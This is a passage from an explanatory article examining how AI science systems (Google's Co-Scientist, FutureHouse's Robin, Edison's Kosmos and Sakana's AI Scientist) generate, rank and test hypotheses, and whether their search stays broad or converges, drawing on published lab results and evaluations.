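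However, new hypotheses in Co-Scientist never overwrite old ones, so the pool can grow. In many evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidates by repeated selection and variation, offspring replace weaker members of a fixed-size population, and a whole type can be lost. If we treat the variants as identical to one another and wholly unlike B, adding the two new variants lowers the Vendi Score from 1.65 to 1.51, but there are still two distinct ideas. The gut hypothesis remains in the pool, though with a smaller share and perhaps without its place on the shortlist.

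The protection is incomplete because reviews and the removal of duplicates can still eliminate hypotheses. It also doesn't bring a neglected hypothesis back into consideration, but the scientist can. Co-Scientist accepts reviews and new hypotheses from its users during a run and enters their hypotheses in the same tournament. A liver specialist who noticed B in the cluster display could write a stronger version, which would start at a rating of 1200 like any other hypothesis.

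## Google's Co-Scientist: what the published results show about breadth

Co-Scientist's agents can widen the pool of hypotheses or narrow it, and the design alone doesn't show which effect is stronger. The main source of measurements is *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Co-Scientist*, which Google's researchers published in *Nature* in May 2026. They tracked tournament ratings, asked experts for their opinions, evaluated individual agents and tested some of the hypotheses in the laboratory. Most of the results are about the quality of the best hypotheses, and only a few are about breadth.

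### Ratings that rise during a run

Google's researchers analysed Elo ratings from runs on 203 research goals and found that the top ratings rose as the system spent more time on a goal. They take this as a sign that the hypotheses were improving.

But Elo ratings are relative, so the pool's average stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. The highest rating also tends to rise with the size of the pool, even when all the hypotheses are equally good and the judge picks winners by tossing a coin. In that case, with random opponents and a K of 32, as in the earlier example, the ratings will have a standard deviation of about 54 points after many matches. The highest rating then averages about 1280 in a pool of ten and about 1335 in a pool of a hundred.

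Chance can't explain a very large rise, since going from a hundred hypotheses to a thousand adds only about 40 more points, but its effect is still a reason to check the ratings against an outside measure. Google's researchers did this by having Co-Scientist answer questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They ranked its answers in the tournament and found that answers with higher ratings were more often correct. So the ratings carry information about quality, at least for questions with a known answer. They may be less reliable for open research goals, where it is harder to judge which experiments are promising.

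None of this depends on how varied the hypotheses are. In the fibrosis example, hypothesis A1 reached an Elo rating of 1245 by beating three variants of itself.

### Comparisons with other models and with experts

In a smaller comparison based on 15 research goals written by experts, Google's researchers compared ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, other language models' answers and the experts' own best guesses. Co-Scientist's hypotheses received the highest ratings once it had used enough computation. This is evidence that the scaffold improves on the base model's results, although a language model again gave the ratings.

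This comparison used each competitor's strong proposals rather than its whole range, so it doesn't measure breadth. To compare breadth, one would give Co-Scientist and a plain language model the same number of attempts at each goal, say 200, and count the distinct ideas. The plain model might well produce fewer, given how quickly the generator in the Stanford experiment ran out of new ideas. But it might also produce more, because no tournament would steer it toward earlier winners.

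Experts then rated the results for 11 of the goals. On a scale of 1 to 5, Co-Scientist's hypotheses averaged 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. These ratings are useful because the others come from models, but 11 goals is a small sample, and the experts were judging proposals that nobody had yet carried out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang's follow-up study showed how much such judgments can change after the work is done.

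The novelty score is based on comparing each hypothesis with the published literature, not with the other hypotheses in the pool. It therefore doesn't measure variety, though it is the figure most easily mistaken for such a measure.

### Tests of single agents

Google's researchers also tested parts of the system separately. In one test, they asked it to rate the novelty of ideas that were already in the literature. It gave them a score of 6.14 without access to search and 2.38 with it.

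The large drop suggests that the novelty check can remove the familiar answers that a model repeats most. But a reviewer that lowered every score after a search would produce the same drop, so the figure is most informative when compared with the scores of ideas that really are new. The test also shows a weakness in the Reflection agent's first review, which uses no outside tools. If a model without search rates published ideas at 6.14, that review will probably miss many of them, and the later review will have to catch them.

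Another test examined the Evolution agent, which rewrites leading hypotheses. With it, Co-Scientist's precision on GPQA (the share of its answers that were correct) rose from 70.9% to 75.4%, so the share of wrong answers fell by about 15% in relative terms.

On a multiple-choice question, however, higher precision usually means less variety. If 70.9% of the answers to a four-option question are correct and the rest are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the effective number of answers, measured by entropy, is about 2.5. At 75.4% correct, it is about 2.3. This loss of variety is harmless because only wrong answers become rarer. But a research goal such as reversing liver fibrosis may have several good answers, and GPQA doesn't test whether the Evolution agent would keep them separate or merge them into one.

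The test of the Generation agent is more relevant to breadth. Google's researchers found that the agent's varied strategies, such as searching the literature and simulating a debate, contributed correct hypotheses, which is a reason to keep several strategies. How much breadth they add depends on how much they overlap. If two strategies each solve 70 of 100 problems, together they might solve only the same 70, or they might solve all 100. Counting the problems that only one strategy solves would show what that strategy adds, but it would still measure correct answers rather than the range of ideas tried.

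### What the Proximity agent's test measures

The Proximity agent estimates how similar hypotheses are, so a test of it could provide evidence of breadth. For pairs of hypotheses, Google's researchers compared the agent's similarity score with the difference between the two hypotheses' quality scores. Hypotheses that the agent rated as more similar tended to have closer quality scores. The researchers infer from this correlation that the agent supports "comprehensive exploration".

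The correlation between the agent's similarity scores and hypothesis quality is evidence that the scores are meaningful, since noise would have no relation to quality. But it doesn't show that the hypotheses cover a broad range of ideas, because the same correlation could appear within a narrow range.

Suppose a narrow pool and a broad pool each contain three hypotheses, with quality scores of 6, 7 and 8. The hypotheses in the narrow pool are close variants of one another, while those in the broad pool are eight times as far apart.

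| | Narrow pool | Broad pool |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from X to Y | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Distance from Y to Z | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Distance from X to Z | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of distance with quality difference | 1 | 1 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Vendi Score (effective number of ideas) | 1.23 | 2.31 |

The quality differences are 1, 1 and 2 in both pools and rise in step with the distances, so the correlation is perfect in both, even though the second pool is far more varied. Multiplying all the distances by the same number does not change a correlation, so a system that proposed only TGF-β blockers could pass the Proximity agent's test as well as one that also proposed targeting the gut, the immune system and the liver's own repair.

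The test also includes only hypotheses that the system has written, as the proximity graph does, so missing approaches don't weaken the correlation. Using distances directly wouldn't change this. Coverage can only be measured against something outside the pool, such as a list of plausible mechanisms that specialists drew up beforehand. One could then count how many of them appeared in the run. Counting clusters after removing duplicates would be easier, and would at least show how many separate directions the system had found.

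The correlation is useful for deciding which hypotheses to review. If hypotheses in the same cluster have similar quality, a few reviews of one member help predict the quality of the others, and the system can use its next reviews on other clusters. That would be a good reason to sample every cluster before examining any of them closely. Whether a run does this depends on the Supervisor and the Ranking agent, and the correlation is not evidence of how they behave.

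### Leukaemia drugs

Laboratory experiments are the strongest evidence that Co-Scientist can produce useful hypotheses, but they cover a limited type of hypothesis. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026), which covered the *Nature* article and a companion paper about another system, noted that both groups presented only biological data and mostly simple proposals that a certain drug would work for a certain disease.

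Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing cancer of the blood and bone marrow. Scientists tested five of them on leukaemia cells and found three active. They then tested three less familiar candidates, one of which was active.

The second group had a lower success rate, but eight drugs are too few to show that moving away from familiar ideas was the cause. Four of the eight worked, and if those four had been distributed between the groups at random, the group of five would have contained at least three of them half of the time.

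The success rates also depend on people's choices. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI systems that take part in experiments, expert scientists guided the work and chose which candidates to test in the laboratory first. The review describes the results as evidence for the tested hypotheses, which included drug combinations, and not as a demonstration that the treatments help patients. The experts' role matters even more for breadth, because they could have picked five drugs with different mechanisms from a repetitive list, or five similar drugs from a varied one, and either choice could have led to three successes.

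### Targets for liver fibrosis

The liver study shows the range better because it lists the targets Co-Scientist chose alongside a scientist's own choices. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the system for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes in the disease. Epigenomic changes are chemical and structural changes that affect which genes a cell uses without altering the DNA sequence. The request ruled out most other explanations of fibrosis, including the gut hypothesis from the earlier example.

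Co-Scientist suggested targeting three groups of proteins. HDACs remove chemical tags from the proteins that DNA winds around, DNMT1 helps maintain chemical marks on the DNA itself, and BRD4 binds to some of the tags and promotes gene activity. For comparison, Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher and an author of the study, reviewed the literature and chose two other epigenomic targets.

The team tested drugs against all five targets on tiny lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue. They added TGF-β to cause scarring and checked whether each drug prevented it.

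| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Effect on scarring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | Three BRD4 inhibitors | Blocked by all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | One DNMT1 inhibitor | Not reduced; the drug was toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | One EZH2 inhibitor | Not reduced |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | One SMARCA2/4 inhibitor | Not reduced |

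Four of Co-Scientist's five candidate drugs worked. The five drugs acted on three targets, and two of those targets had a drug that worked. The count by target is more relevant to breadth, because three drugs that block the same protein test nearly the same idea.

The comparison with Peltz is suggestive but weak. Two of the five targets worked, and if it were random who had picked which target, there would be a 30% chance that both were Co-Scientist's. One of Peltz's choices also had respectable support, since EZH2 inhibitors had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, but the drug failed in the human tissue.

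Vorinostat, a cancer drug already approved in the United States, attracted the most attention. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring, measured by changes in how DNA is packed inside the cells, not by the amount of scar tissue. Vorinostat did about as well on this measure as three drugs the team already knew to be effective, which reduced the same changes by 84%, 94% and 100%. The BRD4 inhibitor reduced them by 43%.

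Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite earlier experiments in which it kept scar-producing cells from becoming active and reduced liver injury and fibrosis in rodents. Co-Scientist had found a lead that a few papers contained and the field had mostly ignored. Finding such leads is different from proposing a mechanism that no paper suggests, but it is still a form of breadth, and a system that can read thousands of papers should be better at it than a person.

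Whether the two successful targets, HDAC and BRD4, count as one idea or two depends on how they are measured, as it does for written hypotheses. In an analysis of microscope images, drugs against the two targets had similar effects. When the team sorted the cells by type, the effects differed. The HDAC inhibitor vorinostat shifted scar-producing cells toward a type that appears to inhibit fibrosis, while the BRD4 inhibitor increased a different type. Co-Scientist had therefore found two distinct routes within the area it was asked about.

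The test tissue also limited the range of hypotheses tested. It contained no immune cells, so a hypothesis that fibrosis depends on them would have been hard to test. Laboratories will tend to choose the Co-Scientist proposals that their equipment can handle, so their successes will cluster among those proposals.

### How pieces of DNA move between bacteria

The most widely discussed case tested Co-Scientist on a question whose answer the researchers already knew. José Penadés of Imperial College London and colleagues had spent years studying a family of mobile genetic elements, pieces of DNA that can move from one bacterium to another. They wanted to know how the same elements could spread among different bacterial species. These elements build their own protein shells but need tails to attach to new hosts. The team found that the elements take tails from different phages, the viruses that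 infect bacteria, and that the tail determines which species they can enter.

The finding was still unpublished when Google's researchers approached the team. Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team decided to give the system a question they had already explored in their own experiments. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) write in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that they chose this design because a new hypothesis can take decades to validate, whereas researchers can immediately check one against an unpublished result they already have.

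Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days, and that the first matched the team's own. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

In 2025, New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reported that the system had received the team's 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails, so it already had a key part of the answer. At the time of that paper, the researchers believed that an element could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up tails floating outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it overlooked the supposed restriction that had held the researchers back.

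Penadés replied that the pieces had been published, but separately, and that the system had put them together. He also said that his team had asked other AI systems the same question and that none had found the answer.

The reply and the objection can both be right. The other systems' failure is good evidence that the problem was not trivial, and the objection is a good reason not to treat the result as an invention from nothing. Supplying the paper about stealing tails probably also made the system more likely to write a hypothesis about tails and less likely to write one about something else. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one or two of the supplied papers often dominated a model's ideas.

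The match with the team's answer is weak evidence of breadth in any case, because a system that considered only tails could have produced it. The other four explanations are better evidence. In an interview quoted in *sparks of original thought*, an online discussion of the case, Penadés said that all four made sense, and that the team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. So the list included an idea that a group of specialists had not considered in years of work on the problem. This is the clearest sign of breadth in any of the laboratory cases, although it rests on one scientist's judgment of one list.

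### The August 2026 extension

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, August 2026) presents an extended version of Co-Scientist, with results that go beyond drugs to materials science, biology and computer science.

In materials science, Co-Scientist designed a safer chemical route to MXenes, a family of very thin materials. The route produced a layered material that resembles the intended one, but the team has not yet confirmed its atomic structure. Co-Scientist also adapted recipes for three single-layer materials to one laboratory's equipment, and all three materials grew on the first attempt.

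In the biological test, Co-Scientist used a small number of images to predict the patterns that engineered *E. coli* bacteria form as they spread at different doses of a chemical that switches on their added genes. The predictions matched unpublished measurements. In computer science, the system found a way to organise a language model's work on medical questions that outscored six leading models on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions.

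These results go beyond the straightforward drug hypotheses that Ars Technica remarked on, since a recipe, a prediction and a program design are quite different kinds of output. They show that the system is useful for many goals, but none of the results in the study's abstract measures how varied its ideas are for a single goal. If anything, the first-attempt successes are a benefit of narrow search, because a laboratory that wants a working recipe needs only one good proposal.

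In one part of the study, thirty experts wrote 450 reviews of papers the system had generated, without knowing which version of the system had produced each paper. The modules meant to make the system more reliable reduced fabricated claims and plagiarism. Like the novelty score, a plagiarism check compares each paper with existing work, not with the system's other papers.

### Convergence within a run and across laboratories

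In the *Nature* article, Google's researchers describe a run as "progressive convergence" on good hypotheses. They also warn that wide use of such systems could make research more uniform by steering scientists in the same directions. These statements are compatible because the convergence happens within one run, while the warning is about the combined output of many runs for many laboratories.

A system can suggest varied hypotheses within each run but repeat them across runs. For example, ten laboratories might give it the same goal, and each run might consider the same 40 distinct mechanisms and return the best five. If the ranking is consistent, all ten laboratories receive the same five, and the other 35 go untested. If each laboratory instead received five of the 40 at random, together they would cover about 29, although each run would look just as broad as before.

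Choosing shortlists at random would make the average proposal worse. How much worse depends on how well the ranking predicts experimental success. If a question has one correct answer that the judge can identify, as with GPQA, every laboratory should receive that answer. But half of the proposed drugs failed in vitro in the leukaemia tests. With that failure rate, the difference between fifth and fifteenth place may mean little, and ten laboratories testing the same five candidates would waste much of their effort.

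Running the same goal many times and comparing the shortlists would measure the risk directly. Shortlists from real laboratories would differ more than those from such repeats, because scientists add their own constraints, papers and hypotheses. According to Nature Asia, Google's team designed the system to work with a scientist always involved. That involvement can narrow a single run while making different laboratories' runs less alike. In the liver study, Peltz's team confined the search to epigenomic changes, whereas a group that studies the gut would have asked for something else.

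## Robin and Kosmos: how two other discovery systems choose what to explore

The companion paper to the Co-Scientist article in *Nature* describes Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse. Robin starts from the name of a disease and proposes drugs to test against it. The paper's preprint, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes the system's steps and prompts, and FutureHouse has released the code. Many of the same researchers built Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025. Kosmos starts from a dataset and looks for discoveries in it. Robin narrows its options through tournaments, while Kosmos relies on a memory that all its agents share.

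### From one disease to thirty drugs

Robin has three specialised agents. Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes longer ones, and Finch analyses experimental data. OpenAI's o4-mini generates the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares them.

For a given disease, o4-mini writes background questions and Crow answers them. o4-mini then uses the answers to propose ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. Each proposal includes an assay, which is a laboratory test on cells that would show whether a drug counteracts the mechanism. Crow reports on each proposal, the judge compares the reports in pairs, and the winning proposal becomes the plan. o4-mini then proposes 30 drugs for that one assay, Falcon investigates each drug, and a second tournament ranks them for the scientists.

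| Stage | Options | Pairs compared | Taken forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms, each with an assay | 10 | All 45 | 1 |
| Drugs for the chosen assay | 30 | 300 of 435 | 5 in the first published test |

The first tournament narrows the search far more than the second, because nine of the ten mechanisms drop out before Robin proposes any drugs for them. Robin could propose three drugs for each mechanism, but the laboratory would then have to set up ten assays. The judge's prompt also favours assays that are simple and quick to read, so a mechanism that is hard to reproduce in a dish can lose even if it matters more to patients.

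At first, a language model chose the order of Robin's steps. It almost always chose the same order, so the team replaced the model with a fixed program. Robin therefore has nothing like Co-Scientist's Supervisor, which can shift effort from one way of producing hypotheses to another during a run.

### How the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options

A tournament leaves a list of results, each recording that one option beat another. Robin turns them into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option a positive strength p and sets the probability that option i beats option j at

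$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An option with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three matches out of four. The software looks for the strengths that make the actual results most probable and ranks the options by strength. This also ranks options that never faced each other. If X wins three of four matches against Y, and Y wins three of four against Z, the best-fitting strengths are 9, 3 and 1, and X should beat Z nine times in ten.

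Elo ratings use the same formula. Replacing p with 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, gives Elo's expected score, so strengths of 3 and 1 correspond to a gap of 191 Elo points. Elo adjusts two ratings after each match, and *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) interprets each adjustment as a small step toward the best-fitting Bradley-Terry values. Robin instead fits those values to all the results at once. The order of the matches then makes no difference, as *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of language models as judges, points out. Suppose two hypotheses start at 1200, play each other twice and win once each. With a K of 32, Elo puts the winner of the second match about three points ahead, while Bradley-Terry rates them equal.

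Robin also avoids a weakness of Co-Scientist's tournament, which pairs similar hypotheses more often and has ratings that are hard to compare across separate clusters. Robin picks its 300 pairs of drugs at random, so each drug is compared 20 times on average, with other drugs of every kind.

None of this makes the shortlist more varied. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) explains that rating models of this family assume a single number describes each competitor. That number doesn't show which competitors are similar. Two versions of one drug should get nearly the same rating and finish close together. If the judge prefers one mechanism, a more accurate ranking will more reliably put drugs with that mechanism at the top.

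### Duplicates on Robin's lists

Ghareeb and colleagues describe no step that removes near-duplicates or reserves places for different mechanisms. Variety depends on the prompts, which ask for "distinct" proposals and tell the model to spread its literature queries widely. The preprint also prints ten candidates for each of ten further diseases, and these lists vary a great deal in breadth:

| Disease | The ten candidates |
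|---|---|
| Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Ten drugs with ten different targets |
| Glaucoma | Five drugs that block the enzyme ROCK, and five others |
| Chronic kidney disease | Ten drugs that act on one inflammatory pathway |
| Friedreich's ataxia | Nine drugs, one of them under two names |
| Sarcopenia (loss of muscle with age) | Nine drugs, one of them under two names |

The drug with two names is elamipretide, also known as SS-31. It appears twice on two lists, which is good evidence that nothing in the workflow checks for repeats. If the five other drugs on the glaucoma list count as separate kinds, the list's effective number of kinds is about 4.5 out of a possible 10.

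Robin chooses one mechanism before it proposes any drugs, so its second stage may be working as it should when it lists ten ways of blocking one pathway in kidney disease. The list is still a poor guide to the range of possible treatments.

### Two rounds of tests for a cause of blindness

FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms. It ranked highest the idea of boosting phagocytosis, the process by which cells engulf and clear away debris, in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer behind the light-sensing cells. It then reviewed about 400 papers and proposed 30 drugs.

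According to the preprint, the scientists tested the top five candidates, one of them a combination of two compounds. FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as ten. The five in the preprint act on different molecules, so the drugs on this shortlist were varied, although they all had to work through phagocytosis.

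Y-27632, a ROCK inhibitor, increased phagocytosis. The team traced the suggestion to a single paper in the literature search that had reported the effect in human retinal cells. As with vorinostat in the liver study, the system had proposed an existing lead that others had not pursued.

Based on the first round's results, Robin suggested measuring which genes Y-27632 switches on. The experiment found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, which made ABCA1 a possible new drug target. Robin also used the results to propose a second set of drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase, so the effect seems real but its size is uncertain.

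The winner of the second round, ripasudil, was a ROCK inhibitor like the winner of the first, but the round as a whole was broader. The preprint lists 15 compounds besides the first five candidates, and ripasudil is the only ROCK inhibitor among them. At least nine of the ten compounds tested in the second round therefore worked in some other way.

KL001, one of the 15, is the better sign of breadth. In an update for the *Nature* publication, Rodriques and colleagues report that Robin proposed using it to increase phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm, a mechanism that, to their knowledge, nobody had suggested before. The *Nature* paper also includes tests in primary human retinal cells. Nature Asia notes that the treatments still need preclinical and clinical trials.

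### How far the judge agrees with experts

Ghareeb and colleagues had experts compare pairs of Robin's drug proposals, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. Two random selections of ten from 30 would share 3.3 on average, so the agreement is substantial, though some is expected because the judge's instructions were based on expert choices.

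The judge was also more consistent than the experts. It made the same choice 88% of the time when shown the same pair again, compared with 61% for the experts and 50% expected by chance. Consistency is valuable in a judge, but, as with Co-Scientist, it can lead several laboratories to similar shortlists. Experts who often reverse themselves would unintentionally spread the laboratories' efforts more widely.

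The instructions also favor familiar ideas. They give the highest priority to existing evidence for a drug and rank novelty last of five criteria, counting it only when the science is plausible and the drug reasonably safe. This ranking reflects the experts' own preferences and is sensible for choosing a treatment, but it puts little-studied mechanisms at a disadvantage because they have less evidence behind them almost by definition.

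### Kosmos: one memory for two hundred tasks

Kosmos needs a dataset and a research objective, such as explaining why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. It works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some searching the literature and others writing code to analyse the data. It adds summaries of the results to a shared memory, which it uses to propose the next cycle's tasks. When it judges the objective complete, it writes up its main discoveries. An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, which together cover about 1,500 papers.

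*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) calls this memory a structured world model. In a later post on the system's engineering, Edison Scientific describes the world model as the agent's predictions of how experiments will turn out, which suggests it is closer to a working theory than to a log of results.

A shared memory can prevent repetition. In the first section's example of a lopsided model, ten independent requests yielded about six distinct ideas. If the model could look up earlier tasks and avoid repeating them, ten tasks would cover ten ideas. But the same memory could make one early result so prominent that all ten tasks follow it up. Mitchener and colleagues describe no rule that reserves tasks for neglected directions, so the balance between following up early results and exploring new directions depends on what the language model proposes when it reads the memory.

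The mouse study is an example of such steering. Early analyses pointed to nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, so later tasks concentrated on them. Kosmos searched the literature and found support for the idea that cooled brains recycle nucleotides to save energy. It also tested a rival explanation, that the brains were making new nucleotides, and found little sign of it. In this case, the early focus led Kosmos to the same conclusion as the scientists who had collected the data.

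A study of type 2 diabetes is more worrying. Kosmos created a score to rank pairs of genetic variants and genes, then focused on a variant that appeared in six of the ten highest-scoring pairs. The score multiplies the other evidence by the probability that the variant itself affects the disease. That probability is the same for all six pairs, so a single piece of evidence helped put them all in the top ten. Independent data did support a link between the variant's region and the disease, but the ranking made the case for this variant look stronger than it was and left less room for others.

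### Counting findings

Mitchener and colleagues had experts assess 102 statements from three Kosmos reports, and the experts judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature and 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. The last figure is imprecise because it is based on only 19 statements, of which 11 were judged accurate. But interpretations are the closest of the three to hypotheses, so a count of Kosmos's ideas would include many wrong ones.

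The team also asked academic research groups to evaluate runs after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. The number of valuable findings rose linearly with the number of cycles. The groups estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average, about twice their estimate for the findings at cycle 5.

This is good evidence that Kosmos keeps producing useful material for at least 20 cycles, but it doesn't show that the later findings open new directions. The questionnaire covered the number of valuable or significant findings, their depth and their novelty to the field, but not whether they overlapped. Ten findings could therefore be ten separate mechanisms or ten consequences of one. The estimated work also only doubled while the number of cycles quadrupled, possibly because later findings extended earlier ones or because the groups counted the background reading once.

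The final reports suggest that each run pursues only a few directions. An average run ends with three or four discoveries, each made up of about 25 claims and based on eight or nine tasks. Together, the discoveries draw on at most about 36 of the run's roughly 200 tasks. A run may explore far more than its report shows, since the other tasks could include abandoned directions as well as dead ends.

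Longer runs don't always give better reports. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but the researchers found the discoveries from cycle 8 more cohesive than those from the end. They rewrote the titles and summaries by hand from the earlier report and had Kosmos produce a final version from all 35 cycles.

### When the same objective leads somewhere else

Mitchener and colleagues warn that independent runs of Kosmos may not make the same discoveries, and that the wording of the objective affects the directions Kosmos takes. In some studies, preparing the data differently also changed its focus. Scientists could not redirect the 2025 version during a run, so starting another run was the main way to explore an alternative. In *Announcing Kosmos*, Edison Scientific says that it often runs the system several times on one objective to sample different avenues, and that runs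 often go "down rabbit holes".

Because its runs differ, Kosmos is less likely than a system that ranks ideas very consistently to send every laboratory in the same direction. But some of these differences could be errors, since many interpretations failed the accuracy check. Mitchener and colleagues do not report how many discoveries two runs typically share, or how many of the unshared ones are correct.

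The team repeated parts of the work. For a discovery about ageing brain cells, they gave the data-analysis agent the finished claim and the same data five times, and all five analyses supported it. This shows that the claim is reproducible once someone has stated it, but not that a fresh run would have come up with it. A study of how brain cells connect was a better test, because the team reran the whole system with older models. The second run reproduced both main findings, so at least some strong patterns in a dataset can be found again even when the models change.

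## Sakana's AI Scientist: where the tree search branches

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, does research on machine learning. Its experiments are computer programs, so it doesn't need a laboratory. The 2024 version tested each idea through a single sequence of experiments. The 2025 version, AI Scientist-v2, uses a tree search instead, in which any attempt can lead to several further attempts. All the branches of a tree test the same idea, so even a tree with dozens of nodes covers only one idea.

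### The 2024 version: one idea after another

In *The AI Scientist* (2024), Lu, Lu and colleagues gave the system a template for each topic, a small working program that trains a model on a standard task. The three topics were diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step; small language models; and grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. For each template, the team supplied one or two example ideas and had the system propose 50 more.

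The system proposed ideas one at a time. Each prompt contained the template's code, all the earlier ideas, and instructions to propose another and explain how it differed. The growing list of ideas, which the team calls an archive, discourages exact repeats, but new ideas also draw on it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work, describes the new ideas as variations or extensions of those in the archive.

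The archive can include review scores from finished papers, so that later ideas can build on successful ones. In the published runs, the team left the scores out and generated all the ideas first, which made it easier to run the experiments in parallel. The pool therefore couldn't drift toward ideas that had already succeeded, as Co-Scientist's can, but the system also couldn't use its experimental results to choose new ones.

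To check novelty, the model searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds and saw the top ten results each time. Its instructions were to be a harsh critic and to call an idea novel if it had found no paper with significant overlap, so an idea could pass because the search missed a similar paper. Across three templates and four base models, 515 of 616 ideas (84%) passed. The rate ranged from 70% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but each model judged its own ideas, so a high rate could mean better ideas or more lenient judging.

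### Known ideas and repeated ideas

An outside test showed how lenient the novelty check could be. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) had the system look for ways to cut the energy use of recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products. It labelled all ten of its ideas as novel, along with both of the evaluators' example ideas. Several were already known. One was micro-batching, an established way of splitting up training data. Another was e-fold cross-validation, one of the evaluators' examples, which appeared under that exact name in papers on Semantic Scholar.

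The ten ideas also stayed close to the template. The evaluators' program used matrix factorisation, a standard recommendation method, and trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps. Eight of the ten titles mention one or the other. The ideas apply different techniques, such as pruning and lower numerical precision, but nearly all modify the same small program. The instructions encouraged this by calling for ideas that the system could investigate with the code provided.

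The experiments changed the template only slightly. Beel and colleagues found that the first round of edits lengthened the code by 8% on average, and later rounds added much less. Five of the twelve experiments never ran successfully. The test covered one topic and one template and used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. But Kong and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to June 2026, conclude that leading models still don't judge novelty reliably.

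Lu and colleagues list repetition among the 2024 version's failings because it often produced "very similar ideas across different runs and even models". Even a perfect novelty check would not prevent this, and the archive can't either because it covers only one run. A second run starts with the same template and examples, so the model's most probable ideas come up again.

Of the ten papers the team chose to showcase, four are about diffusion models, and two of those split the network that removes noise into two parts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two ideas are similar. To reduce such overlap, they suggest giving the system recent papers to read or letting it pursue its best ideas further. Pursuing ideas further would probably make runs differ more from one another, since their experiments would lead in different directions, but it would also make each run narrower.

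One paper in the showcase connected grokking with compression, the idea that a network generalises once it has found a shorter description of its data. The system's automated reviewer gave the paper 3 out of 10, the joint lowest score of the ten. Lu and colleagues thought the idea was particularly interesting but poorly carried out. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a human researcher later pursued the same idea independently and published it. Selecting ideas by the scores of their finished papers would have dropped this one because of its execution.

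### How version 2 proposes ideas

AI Scientist-v2 starts from a description of a topic, such as a workshop's call for papers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) compare the system's ideas to grant proposals in *The AI Scientist-v2*. Each has a title, a short hypothesis, a summary of related work, and lists of planned experiments and risks. The prompt again includes all the earlier proposals, with an instruction to write one that differs from them. The model must search the literature at least once before it finalises a proposal, so the search results can now shape the idea as well as rule it out.

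The model then revises each proposal over several rounds, with instructions to keep to the spirit of the original idea unless there are glaring problems. Any variety in the list therefore has to come from the first version of each proposal. A similar prompt failed to prevent repeats in the Stanford experiment, but version 2 had a much easier task in its best-known test because it wrote only about twenty proposals at a time.

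Sakana says the new version no longer relies on templates written by people. The blogger lovkush points out in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* that the idea step still takes human-written code as input. But this code is generic and suits a wide range of machine-learning questions, whereas each 2024 template was a complete experiment on one topic. It should therefore constrain the ideas less than the template did in Beel and colleagues' test.

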